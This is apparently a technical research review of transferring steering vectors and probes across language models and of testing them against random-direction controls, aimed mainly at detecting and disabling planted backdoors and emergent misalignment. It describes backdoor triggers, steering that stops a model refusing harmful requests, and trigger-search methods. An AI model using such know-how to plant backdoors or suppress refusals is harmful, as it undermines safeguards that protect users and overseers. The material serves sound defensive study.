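In two fine-tunes of one base model, a direction at a given layer tends to represent much the same thing, so a researcher can add the source model's vector to the target model unchanged. Running the same ordinary text through both models takes little compute and shows how far their activations have drifted apart. The transfer can still fail, as it did between the two Olmo fine-tunes, where removing the other model's direction made misalignment worse.

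Carrying a direction between models with different bases requires a map that translates one model's activations into the other's, even when their residual streams have the same width, as in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Fitting the map

The usual map multiplies the source activation h_S by a matrix A and adds an offset p:

h_T ≈ A h_S + p

To fit the map, one runs the same texts through both models and records a pair of activations for each text. Models from different families split text into different tokens, so the fifth token in one model may cover different words from the fifth token in the other. Recording activations only at the last token of each text avoids this problem, because by then both models have read the same words. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted their maps this way on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences,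 with no labels for the behaviour they wanted to transfer.

They used ridge regression, which chooses A and p to minimise

Σ_x ‖h_T(x) − A h_S(x) − p‖² + λ‖A‖²

The first term is the translation error over all texts x. The second penalises large entries in A, because a matrix with millions of entries would otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample. They chose λ by testing on another 3,200 texts.

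An orthogonal Procrustes map is more restricted. It can rotate or reflect the source activations but not stretch them. One subtracts each model's mean activation, stacks the results as the rows of two matrices X (source) and Y (target), and computes the singular value decomposition

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ,  R = UVᵀ

The decomposition splits YᵀX into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and R leaves out the stretch Σ. If the models differ in width, R can match only as many dimensions as the narrower model has.

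The researcher also has to choose which two layers to connect. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, recommend layers at a similar relative depth, but their maps connect layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. These models have 26 and 42 layers, so the connected layers are about 77% and 48% of the way through their respective models. Sadeghi and Becker used layers about 44% of the way through each model. When they tested steering towards true answers at ten depths in each model, its strength varied greatly with the layer, so a failure at one layer pair is weak evidence about the others.

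The translated vector also needs a length that suits the target model. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A steering vector of length 5 would be half as long as the activation in Llama and one eight-thousandth as long in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scale the translated vector to length 1 and multiply it by a set fraction of the current activation's length.

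### Why the offset drops out

A steering vector is a displacement, so it translates differently from an activation. If the source activation moves from h to h + v, its translation moves by

[A(h + v) + p] − [Ah + p] = Av

The offset cancels. Sadeghi and Becker give the same derivation and translate a steering vector v as Av. Bello and colleagues instead use Av + p, which adds the same p to every translated vector.

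An example with two dimensions shows what that component can do. Let

A = [0 −1; 2 0],  p = (5, 3)

where the semicolon separates the rows of A. The source activation (1, 1) translates to (4, 5). If a behaviour moves the source by v = (1, 0), to (2, 1), the translation becomes (4, 7). The target should therefore move by (0, 2), which is Av. The other formula gives (5, 5), which is 45 degrees off.

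The problem is worse when comparing several vectors. The opposite behaviour, −v, should translate to (0, −2), but the offset makes it (5, 1), whose cosine similarity with (5, 5) is 0.83. A perpendicular direction, (0, 1), becomes (4, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The vectors for three quite different behaviours now point in similar directions, and steering with any of them mostly adds p.

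How much the offset matters depends on the length of p relative to Av. Bello and colleagues' translated vectors worked, so the offset may have been small in their models, or their code may not follow the printed formula. Steering with p alone would show how much the offset matters.

### Steering and detecting need different maps

Researchers also use directions to detect a behaviour, by taking the dot product of a direction w with the activation. Such a detector (a probe) has to give the same score for the translated activation as for the original, which is a different requirement from producing the right displacement. Sadeghi and Becker fit a second map, B, from target to source and substitute it into the score:

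wᵀh_S ≈ wᵀ(B h_T + q) = (Bᵀw)ᵀh_T + constant

The translated probe is therefore Bᵀw, and the translated steering vector is Av. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 1) becomes (−1, 2) for steering and (−1, 0.5) for detection. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. They would be identical if the map were a pure rotation.

Using the wrong map can ruin the transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker moved steering vectors out of Gemma with the correct map, the vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. When they used the map meant for probes instead, the effect dropped to between −13% and 7%.

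This matters for weight orthogonalisation, which uses the same vector r to detect a component and to subtract it. If r points along (1, 1) in the source, an output of (1, −1) is perpendicular to it, so the edit leaves that output unchanged. In the target, this output corresponds to (1, 2), and orthogonalising against the translated steering vector (−1, 2) wrongly changes it to (1.6, 0.8). Avoiding this error requires two translated vectors, one for detection and one for subtraction, or a map close to a rotation. The cross-model studies discussed here steer and probe but do not edit weights, so they do not show that a translated direction is safe for a permanent repair.

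### From a small model to a larger one

Bello and colleagues tested the most favourable cross-base case, two sizes of Gemma-2 that share a tokeniser and training approach. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text, mixing in chat data for the chat versions, and computed steering vectors as mean differences.

In one test, researchers used 128 harmful requests and 128 ordinary instructions to find the direction that separates the two, then steered with it to stop the model refusing. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmless, with 15 samples at each steering strength. The researchers report that the translated vector had the same effect as the target model's own, whether it was translated from the smaller model or the larger one.

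They also ran 13 multiple-choice tasks, on subjects such as whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each task and strength, they correlated the 9B model's scores under its own vector with its scores under the vector from the 2B model. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The model's scores differ between questions even without steering, and those differences persist whichever vector one adds. Suppose three questions score 1, 2 and 5 without steering, and the model's own vector raises each by 3. A translated vector with no effect would leave the scores at 1, 2 and 5, which correlate perfectly with the 4, 5 and 8 produced by the model's own vector. The mean squared error would reveal this problem, but the reported values, 0.005 to 0.096, are low in absolute terms and hard to interpret without the size of the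 steering effect. Bello and colleagues report no baseline for either measure, which a random vector of the same length would have provided.

Another of their experiments is closer to a backdoor's response. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find the 2B model's features for French text, capital letters and dogs. They then steered the 9B model towards each one by mapping these features to its activations, which worked better than mapping ordinary activations. Some planted triggers also produce French output, so this part of a backdoor can plausibly move between models, although both models here could already write French.

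### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in all six ordered pairs of source and target. One direction raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and another raised the odds of positive words after a review. They compared vectors at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text. The table gives the translated vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own vector. It also gives R², the share of variation in the target's activations that the map predicts, for texts about each behaviour.

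| Source → target | Truthfulness: effect kept | Truthfulness: R² | Sentiment: effect kept | Sentiment: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 64 | 0.16 | 93 | 0.33 |
| Llama → Gemma | 44 | 0.26 | 72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen → Llama | 54 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.24 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53 | 0.25 | 70 | 0.37 |
| Gemma → Llama | 62 | 0.15 | 70 | 0.23 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69 | 0.13 | 81 | 0.28 |

On average, the translated vectors kept 58% of the effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment. Probes transferred better, keeping 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, but this measure has a ceiling and overstates transfer for probes that are already near-perfect. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%.

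A better-fitting map did not mean better steering. For truthfulness, transfer was weakest where R² was highest and strongest where R² was lowest. R² measures how well the map predicts all the variation in the activations, and the direction of interest may account for very little of it. The maps also fitted neutral text much better, with R² between 0.48 and 0.70, so some of the lost effect may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

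Cosine similarity was no more reliable for predicting a vector's effect. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no better than those of vectors computed from shuffled labels. Yet they had at least 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector. Much of the length of Gemma's vector seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment.

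Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map. They run 300 fixed prompts, the anchors, through every model. They centre the anchor activations and scale each to length 1, which gives a matrix Â with one row per anchor. A direction v, also scaled to length 1, then has the coordinates

c = Âv

which are its cosine similarities with the 300 anchors. These lists have the same length in every model, so Kim and Han can average them over several source models. For a new model with anchor matrix Â_T, the steering vector is

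v_T = Â_Tᵀ c

This does not exactly undo the first step, even within one model. If two anchors point along the first axis and one along the second, the direction (1, 1) comes back as (2, 1). The result is also always a combination of the anchors' activations, so with 300 centred anchors it lies in a subspace of at most 299 dimensions, out of Mistral's 4,096.

The main experiment used Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma as sources and Mistral-7B as the target. The table gives Mistral's scores in per cent, and α is the length of the added vector. WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench and XSTest are sets of prompts for testing refusals.

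| Test | No steering | Carried vector, α = −5 | Carried vector, α = 5 | Own vector, α = 5 | Random vector, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 81 | 64 | 86 | 89 | 82 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 33 | 22 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 86 | 54 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Positive sentiment | 66.2 | 49.5 | 72.5 | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| Gender bias | 25 | 32 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Correct maths answers | 64 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |

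Kim and Han report that refusals rose by up to 46 percentage points, but this is the gap between α = −5 and α = 5 on XSTest. Compared with the unsteered model, the vector added 14 points in one direction and removed 32 in the other. On JailbreakBench, it added 32 points, while the random vector added 14. The random vector also raised refusals at α = −5, from 33% to 40%. The scoring may explain this, because a classifier counted every answer it judged safe as a refusal, which could include incoherent answers.

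The drop in refusals on XSTest is better evidence of a real transfer. At α = −5, the carried vector cut refusals from 86% to 54%, while the random vector left them at 86%. But Kim and Han drew only one random vector, so we can't tell how much the effect varies between random vectors.

Their method is supposed to need no labelled examples from the target, but they chose each model's layer by how well its behaviour directions aligned with those of the other models, which appears to use such examples. This probably matters little for detection, because using the layer five-eighths of the way through every model worked about as well. They do not report the same check for steering.

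### Rotations with shuffled controls

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, have stronger controls, but they transfer vectors for single words and not for behaviours. They compute each vector from the model itself, without contrasting prompts:

v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the vector the output layer uses to score word t, and J measures how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. To a first approximation, adding v_t to the activations is the most efficient way to make the model produce word t.

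Researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation on the vectors for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. At layers about halfway through the models, the rotated vector made the intended word the target model's top prediction in 95.5% of tests. The target model's own vector did so in 98.2% of tests, and a vector mapped by ridge regression did so in 91.7%.

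Pushing a model towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely. The rotated vector's side effects on some 2,500 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the target's own vector, compared with 0.85 for ridge. The controls included a random direction and a rotation fitted after shuffling which source word went with which target word. With the shuffled rotation, the correlation was zero or slightly negative. The shuffled rotation is a demanding control because it still produces vectors in the part of the target's space that word vectors occupy, and removes only the correct correspondence between words.

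Most of the gap between the rotation and ridge came from uneven stretching, which a rotation cannot reproduce. In the two-dimensional example, A doubles the first source axis but not the second, so it sends (1, 1) to (−1, 2), whereas the best rotation sends it to (−1, 1). When Murphy and Brostow rescaled the axes using each model's variation before and after rotating, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

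The rotation also worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Across 24 such pairs and four source models, Qwen3-VL named the new object (the elephant, in this example) in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when the vectors came from Qwen3-VL itself. When they placed two copies of a photograph side by side and added the vector to one half, the model named the new object only for that half in 92% of tests.

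For a defender, a word vector covers only the simplest backdoor responses, such as inserting a fixed word. Transferring the vector also saves no work in practice, because anyone with the target's weights can compute the target's own vector for that word. The experiment is more useful as a template for controls. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted a Procrustes map on neutral text. It transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases, but they did not steer with it.

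### Where transfer weakens or fails

In Kim and Han's anchor coordinates, the directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. Gemma-2-9B's average similarity to those four was only 0.19, and for factual questions it was slightly negative. A classifier trained on the other models to distinguish ten behaviours was right 16% of the time on Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. On each of the other four, it was right at least 80% of the time.

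Sadeghi and Becker's fitted maps carried steering vectors into a newer Gemma model with 44% to 72% of the effect of that model's own vectors, so it is too early to conclude that Gemma represents these behaviours differently. They also found that much of Gemma's mean difference is unrelated to the behaviour. This suggests another cause, because Kim and Han's coordinates consist entirely of cosine similarities, which count that irrelevant part in full. Testing both methods on the same Gemma model would show whether the anchors are the problem.

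Some behaviours had no usable dose-response, meaning that the effect did not grow steadily with α. Mistral's gender-bias score rose whether Kim and Han added or subtracted the carried vector, and the random vector had the same effect. Testing gender bias only at α = 5 would have made the transfer look successful. Maths accuracy collapsed in both directions with every vector. Mistral's own vectors failed in much the same way, so these cases are not evidence against the translation between models. Researchers should therefore confirm that the target's own vector works before testing a carried one, and should try both negative and positive values of α.

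Sadeghi and Becker's third direction, which makes a model more likely to say that it doesn't know an answer, transferred least reliably. They measured it on factual questions where the model's wrong answer changed from one attempt to the next. The carried vectors produced 30% to 79% as many extra "don't know" answers as the target's own vector. A random vector with equal side effects produced about 16% as many in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 6% in Gemma, so the weakest of the six transfers may be no better than chance if its target was Qwen. Their cross-model controls for truthfulness and sentiment do not include a random steering vector, so the percentages in the first table have no random baseline. By the criteria they set in advance, 9 of those 12 cases were inconclusive.

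Transfer also weakens as models have less in common. Murphy and Brostow rotated word vectors into image classifiers trained without text, and the vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. Transfer in the other direction gave 20%. Ridge maps did only slightly better, so a less constrained map would not have closed the gap.

### What ordinary text cannot show about a trigger

The behaviours tested in these experiments (refusal, sentiment, truthfulness and producing a given word) have no trigger, and any instruction-tuned model can already produce them. A constant steering vector also transfers only a response. The experiments make it plausible that a backdoor's response can move between models when the target already has the ability, such as switching to French. They leave open whether a map can carry the part of a direction that represents the trigger, or whether a transferred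 direction can disable a backdoor in the target.

There is a specific reason to doubt it. As with the maps for weight vectors, a map fitted on clean text may miss the trigger, because clean activations may hardly vary along the backdoor's direction. If that direction is one of the principal axes of the source activations, ridge regression multiplies the map along it by

s² / (s² + λ)

where s² is the sum of the squared activations along that axis. With s² = 1 and λ = 9, only a tenth of the component survives. With s² = 0, nothing does.

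Suppose again that only the third of three dimensions responds to the trigger, and that the source's backdoor direction is (0.5, 0, 4), where the 0.5 is a confound such as prompt length. A ridge map fitted on clean text drops the 4 and translates the confound. Scaling the result to a standard length then hides the loss by making the vector look as strong as any other. A Procrustes map would keep the length but could still get the sign wrong. Anchor coordinates lose whatever lies outside the anchors' activations. With ridge, one warning sign is that the translated vector, before any rescaling, is much shorter than the translations of ordinary directions of the same original length.

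Adding triggered text to the fitting data would solve this but make the test circular. If the map predicts the target's activations well on both triggered and clean text, Av must be close to the difference between the target's average activations on the two. That difference is the target's own backdoor direction, which the researcher could have computed directly from the same inputs. To make the test informative, a researcher could fit the map on some triggers and test it on another, for example by using the eight-backdoor models of Bouger and colleagues to fit on seven triggers and hold out the eighth.

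At least one team, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), has tried to move backdoor vectors between models with learned maps. The paper that introduced NEEDLE mentions their work, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Bello and colleagues say it relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder and got mixed or negative results with affine maps, the type used here (A and p). They also say it trained the map on the same data that supplied the steering vectors. If that data included the triggered prompts, the circularity applies to those results too.

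A researcher could run a cleaner test by planting the same backdoor separately in two different base models and fitting the map between their activations on data without the trigger. They would then use the map to carry the backdoor direction from the first model to the second, and subtract it from the second model's activations on triggered inputs. They would compare the resulting attack success rate and recovered accuracy with those from subtracting the second model's own backdoor direction and from using a shuffled map. The second model needs the backdoor too, because the test measures whether the carried direction can disable it.

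## Testing specificity with random directions at different layers

Suppose adding a backdoor direction to a model's activations makes it write German on 80% of clean prompts, while adding random directions scaled to the same norm does so on only 2%. The size of the added vector alone then cannot explain the switch to German.

Testing against random directions does not rule out that another meaningful direction would work equally well. The difference between the model's mean activations on ordinary German and English texts might also produce German on 80% of prompts. In that case, the researcher has found a general direction for German output rather than one specific to the trigger.

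### How weak a random opponent is

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given vector. If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the tested vector, the cosine between the two is the first entry of the random unit vector. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d, and the cosine's typical size is 1/√d, or 0.016 when d = 4,096. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The cosines between 320 random directions and a steering vector varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0141, compared with 0.0140 from the formula.

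A typical random vector moves the activation less than 2% as far along the tested direction as the tested vector does. Even a badly estimated vector, with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction, is about 19 times better aligned with it than a typical random vector and may easily outperform one.

Random directions are an even weaker control for removal. Weight orthogonalisation rescales the direction to length 1, so there is no length to match. Removing a random direction takes away a component about 1.6% as long as a typical activation, whereas a backdoor direction may account for much more of a triggered activation. A fairer control removes a direction that accounts for a similar share of the activation. The principal components, the axes along which activations vary most, are good candidates.

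### Why the layer matters

Activations tend to grow with depth, so the random control vector has to be added at the same layer and token positions as the tested vector and match its norm at that layer.

A push at an early layer also passes through more computation, which can amplify or undo it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six language models with long strings of letters from simple random processes. Each process moves between hidden states, and the team found directions that represent the model's estimate of the current state. They pushed activations along one such direction at each layer in turn, then repeated this with a push of the same length in a random direction.

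Later layers largely reversed pushes along the meaningful direction in the first half of the network, an effect researchers call self-repair, but pushes in the second half lasted. Self-repair also affected the random direction, where it occurred at more of the steered layers but was less lasting. The Gemma models did not show this pattern. A vector that has no effect at an early layer may therefore be a good vector whose effect later layers have reversed, and the gap between a real vector and a random one can change with depth. Seeing this requires plotting both at every layer rather than making a single comparison.

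Balcells and colleagues also used a stricter control, in which they pushed the activations towards a randomly chosen estimate of the hidden state. This kept the push within the part of the activation space that the model uses for such estimates, but it did not move the model's predictions towards the intended ones. The equivalent control for a backdoor is to push the activations along the direction of a different trigger.

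### Counting how often chance does as well

If a researcher draws B random vectors and b of them do at least as well as the tested vector, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

The ones added to b and B count the tested vector as one of the draws. With B = 99 and b = 2, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 random vectors. Kim and Han drew one random vector, for which the smallest possible p is 0.5.

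The formula assumes the researcher fixed the layer and strength in advance, but researchers often try every layer and report the best. If they test a useless vector at 32 layers with a 5% threshold, they will get 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 false hits on average. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false hit would be 81%. Neighbouring layers behave alike, which lowers that chance but leaves the average at 1.6. Trying four strengths at each layer raises the average to 6.4.

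Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting results on another does not solve this problem. It removes chance effects that come from the prompts, but a random vector can also happen to align with a sensitive direction at, say, layer 14, and it will still do so on new prompts.

The remedy is to run the same search over layers and strengths with random vectors. For each draw, the researcher takes one random vector per layer, scales it to the tested vector's length at that layer, tries every strength, and keeps the best result across all layers and strengths. Suppose the backdoor direction works best at layer 14, where it triggers the behaviour on 40% of clean prompts. If seven of 99 random draws reach 40% at some layer, the p-value that accounts for the search is 0.08. Comparing results only at layer 14, where none of the random vectors reaches 40%, would give p = 0.01 because it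 ignores the search over layers.

One could instead divide the 5% threshold by 32, but then no result can pass without at least 639 random vectors per layer. Comparing maxima needs only 19 draws, but all the maxima can come from one fragile layer where every vector has a large effect. Ranking each effect among those of the random vectors at the same layer, before picking the best layer, avoids this.

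Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, searched over the same settings for their random vectors as for their real ones. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked examples in English, followed by a maths question in one of 12 other languages. They then added a language vector, the mean activation on text in the other language minus the mean activation on its English version. For each language, they chose among six layers, four strengths and four sets of token positions, or 96 combinations in total. All the vectors they compared for a language had the same length.

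| Vector added | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01 |
| The language's own | 65.87 |
| The most similar language's | 63.59 |
| The least similar language's | 62.10 |
| Random (mean of three draws) | 62.43 |

Random vectors produced 1.42 points of the 4.86-point gain, or 29%. Without this control, all of the gain would have looked like an effect of language. The vector from the least similar language, a meaningful but wrong direction, did no better than a random vector. The language's own vector beat the random average in 10 of the 12 languages, which is good evidence that the direction matters overall. Three random draws are too few to support a claim about any one language, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.25.

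### Three null families

A null family is a rule for generating comparison vectors that should lack the property being tested. Luo and colleagues compared three such families on a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They computed the vector as the mean difference over pairs of contrasting examples and added it at layer 28. They measured its effect on 128 test prompts as the change in a score for choosing the right answer over the wrong one.

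The team adjusted the strength of each vector until it produced a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They matched the vectors this way rather than by length because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. For small disturbances, KL grows with the square of the strength, so a vector that gives 0.4 at full strength gives about 0.1 at half strength. The team set every strength on neutral prompts alone, so they could not tune any vector to the behaviour.

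The isotropic family contains random vectors with every direction equally likely. The PCA family contains random mixtures of the top eight principal components of the model's activations. The sign-randomised family uses the original pairs, but flips the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. This keeps the examples and the method of construction, and is meant to remove only the consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs.

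The tested vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. Each family contained 320 draws.

| Null family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that matched or beat the tested vector | Adjusted p | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
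| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

When no random draw scores above the tested vector, p is 1/321, or 0.0031. Holm's correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which is three here, giving 0.0093. For the sign-randomised family, p is 5/321, or 0.0156, and the correction leaves this largest value unchanged. At the threshold of 0.01, the vector therefore passed against the first two families but not the third. A preliminary run with 100 draws could not have passed, because its smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or 0.03.

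The isotropic vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the tested vector's effect, although they were almost perpendicular to it. About a quarter of the effect might therefore come from pushing the model in any direction. Subtracting the tested vector instead of adding it changed the score by −3.90, which a generic disturbance would not do. This reversal is easy to check and needs no random vectors.

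The random directions in the PCA family were not neutral, because the eight components they were mixed from contained most of the tested vector. If the vector lay entirely within those components, its cosines with random mixtures of them would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value was 0.338, which implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lay there. For a backdoor, components computed from clean text may miss the trigger, as fitted maps can. Random mixtures of them would then again be nearly perpendicular to the tested vector.

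When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 draws, the effect rose steeply at low cosines and then levelled off. Draws with a cosine near 0.30 had 73% of the tested vector's effect, and those near 0.69 had 91%. A vector can therefore have a larger effect than every isotropic draw while pointing mostly in the wrong direction. The team did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact curve may not hold elsewhere.

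They also required the vector to do well on the prompts where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, which failed this requirement against all three families. They do not know how often a good vector would fail this part of the test.

In a later experiment, a vector for continuing English text in French passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The experiment used 999 random draws per family, and the team chose the layers by how well the contrasting pairs agreed with one another, without looking at steering results. The result is encouraging for backdoors that switch the language, but neither pass held up in a sensitivity check that allowed a slight departure from the assumptions behind the randomisation.

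### Why a consistent trigger defeats sign randomisation

The four sign-randomised draws that beat the sycophancy vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies of it. To see why this happens, write the difference for each of n pairs as

d_i = μ + e_i

where μ is the effect common to all pairs and e_i is the variation between them, which averages zero and has a mean squared length of σ². With a random sign ε_i for each pair, the new vector is

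(1/n) Σ ε_i d_i = (1/n)(Σ ε_i) μ + (1/n) Σ ε_i e_i

The signs seldom cancel exactly. Their sum is typically about √n in size, so the squared length of the first term averages |μ|²/n. For the second term it averages σ²/n. Both terms shrink at the same rate as n grows, and matching the strengths scales them back up together. The squared cosine between the new vector and μ is therefore about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + σ²)

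however many pairs the researcher collects. If |μ| is 3 and σ is 1, this is 0.9, which means a typical cosine of 0.95 or −0.95.

In the extreme case, a trigger changes the activation by exactly (0, 1) in every pair. Every draw is then a multiple of (0, 1), and after rescaling, about half the draws equal the tested vector and the rest equal its opposite. The p-value is therefore near 0.5, and the trigger fails the test even though its effect is perfectly consistent.

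Luo and colleagues derive a slightly different formula. In the notation used here, the square of their diagnostic A is

A² = (|μ|² + σ_u²) / (|μ|² + σ²)

where σ_u² is the part of the variation that lies along μ itself. It matters when a trigger varies in strength but not in direction. Suppose it adds (0, 1) on half the prompts and (0, 3) on the others. Then |μ|² is 4 and σ² is 1, so the simpler formula gives 0.8. But every draw still lies along (0, 1), so the true value is 1, which is what A² gives.

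For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the measured standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models.

This is a serious limitation for backdoors, because good steering vectors tend to come from consistent pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviour datasets and found steering more reliable when the pairs' differences pointed in similar directions. A planted backdoor with one exact trigger probably gives very consistent pairs, so if its steering vector failed against the sign-randomised family, we would learn little about the vector.

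Luo and colleagues point out that this overlap does not invalidate the p-value. Its validity depends on whether the two sides of each pair would be interchangeable if the behaviour made no difference. That is doubtful when the triggered prompt is always longer or contains odd text, which is another reason to match the pairs.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative signs removes the first term exactly. The experiment with the French vector did this by using eight of each in every block of 16 pairs. However, the original vector has only positive signs, so these draws can never include it, and the p-value no longer comes from an exact randomisation test. Some overlap can also remain through σ_u².

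If the trigger is known, a more direct test is to recompute the direction for many fake triggers, each against the same clean prompts. Like the real direction, these vectors reflect the extra length and odd text, but they lack the real trigger. Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 fake triggers. With the ten per language that Lasnier and colleagues built, the p-value could be no lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

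### Random controls within and across model families

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran random controls within and between models. He fine-tuned Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, he ran 115 prompts through the fine-tuned and base versions and took the difference in mean activation at the last layer. With no trigger involved, the vector reflects everything that fine-tuning changed. He counted the answers that contained code or referred to insecure code, although most of the prompts had nothing to do with programming.

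Subtracting each model's own vector reduced this number from 70 to 32 in Qwen, 83 to 32 in Llama, 49 to 28 in Gemma and 55 to 17 in Ministral. Syed compared each vector with three controls of the same length: a random vector, one exactly perpendicular to the real vector, and one from the wrong layer. The real vector passed if every control reduced the number by less than half as much.

Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed against all three controls, and the random and perpendicular vectors changed at most two answers. In Gemma, the result depended on the random seed. The random vector achieved at least half the real vector's reduction with the default seed, but not with three others. Testing only one random vector per model is therefore risky. If a quarter of random vectors would cause a failure in each model, three models tested with one vector each would all pass 42% of the time. This failure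 rate is unlikely in the other three models because the controls had tiny effects there, but a single draw cannot exclude it.

The perpendicular control is in effect a second random draw, so it adds less than it seems to. In models of this size, a random vector already has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the real one, so making it exactly perpendicular hardly changes it.

Syed also used fitted maps to transfer each vector to the other three model families. The table shows how many fewer answers contained code, with results for each model's own vector on the diagonal.

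| Source of the vector | Into Qwen | Into Llama | Into Gemma | Into Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 | 46 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma | 43 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Ministral | 1 | 13 | 0 | 38 |

Six of the 12 transfers had a clear effect, but none of the six outperformed random vectors of the same length. Five also failed to outperform the perpendicular vector, and five failed to outperform a vector from the wrong layer or the wrong source. Without these controls, the six transfers would look like strong evidence of a shared misalignment direction. Gemma's vector also worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own vector did, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on finding the right direction.

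The choice of layer may explain why so many vectors worked. Syed steered only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. No later layer or position uses that activation, so the added vector can directly change only the first token of the answer. Almost any vector that replaces an opening token of code with an ordinary word might prevent the rest of the code. Repeating the test at middle layers would show whether the transfers remain nonspecific there.

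Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as donors and Llama as a receiver, but this difference could come from the lengths of the vectors. Gemma's vector affected three other models, Qwen's two, Ministral's one and Llama's none. The reported sizes of the shift between base and fine-tuned activations follow the same order: 614, 96, 24 and 19. A longer vector changes the target's activations more, and a random vector of the same length would change them by the same amount. Scaling every transferred vector to the same fraction of the target's activation length would test this explanation.

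How accurately a transferred vector distinguished the fine-tuned target model from its base version did not predict how many answers it changed. Ministral's vector distinguished fine-tuned Qwen from base Qwen with 85% accuracy but changed one answer, while Gemma's vector was 77% accurate and changed 43.

A separate control used a Qwen model fine-tuned on secure code. Its activations showed no separation from the base model's (50% accuracy, effect size 0.0). Syed concludes that the direction reflects the insecure content rather than fine-tuning itself. But an effect size of 0.0 is surprising, because any fine-tuning should shift the activations a little, so someone should repeat this control before relying on it.

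### Vectors optimised for the response

A vector trained to produce the behaviour is a stricter comparison than a random one. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained such vectors in 2025 to search for unknown triggers. They gave versions of Llama-3.1-8B backdoors with fixed responses, such as refusing to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They then adjusted a steering vector until the model gave the backdoor's response to ordinary prompts without the trigger.

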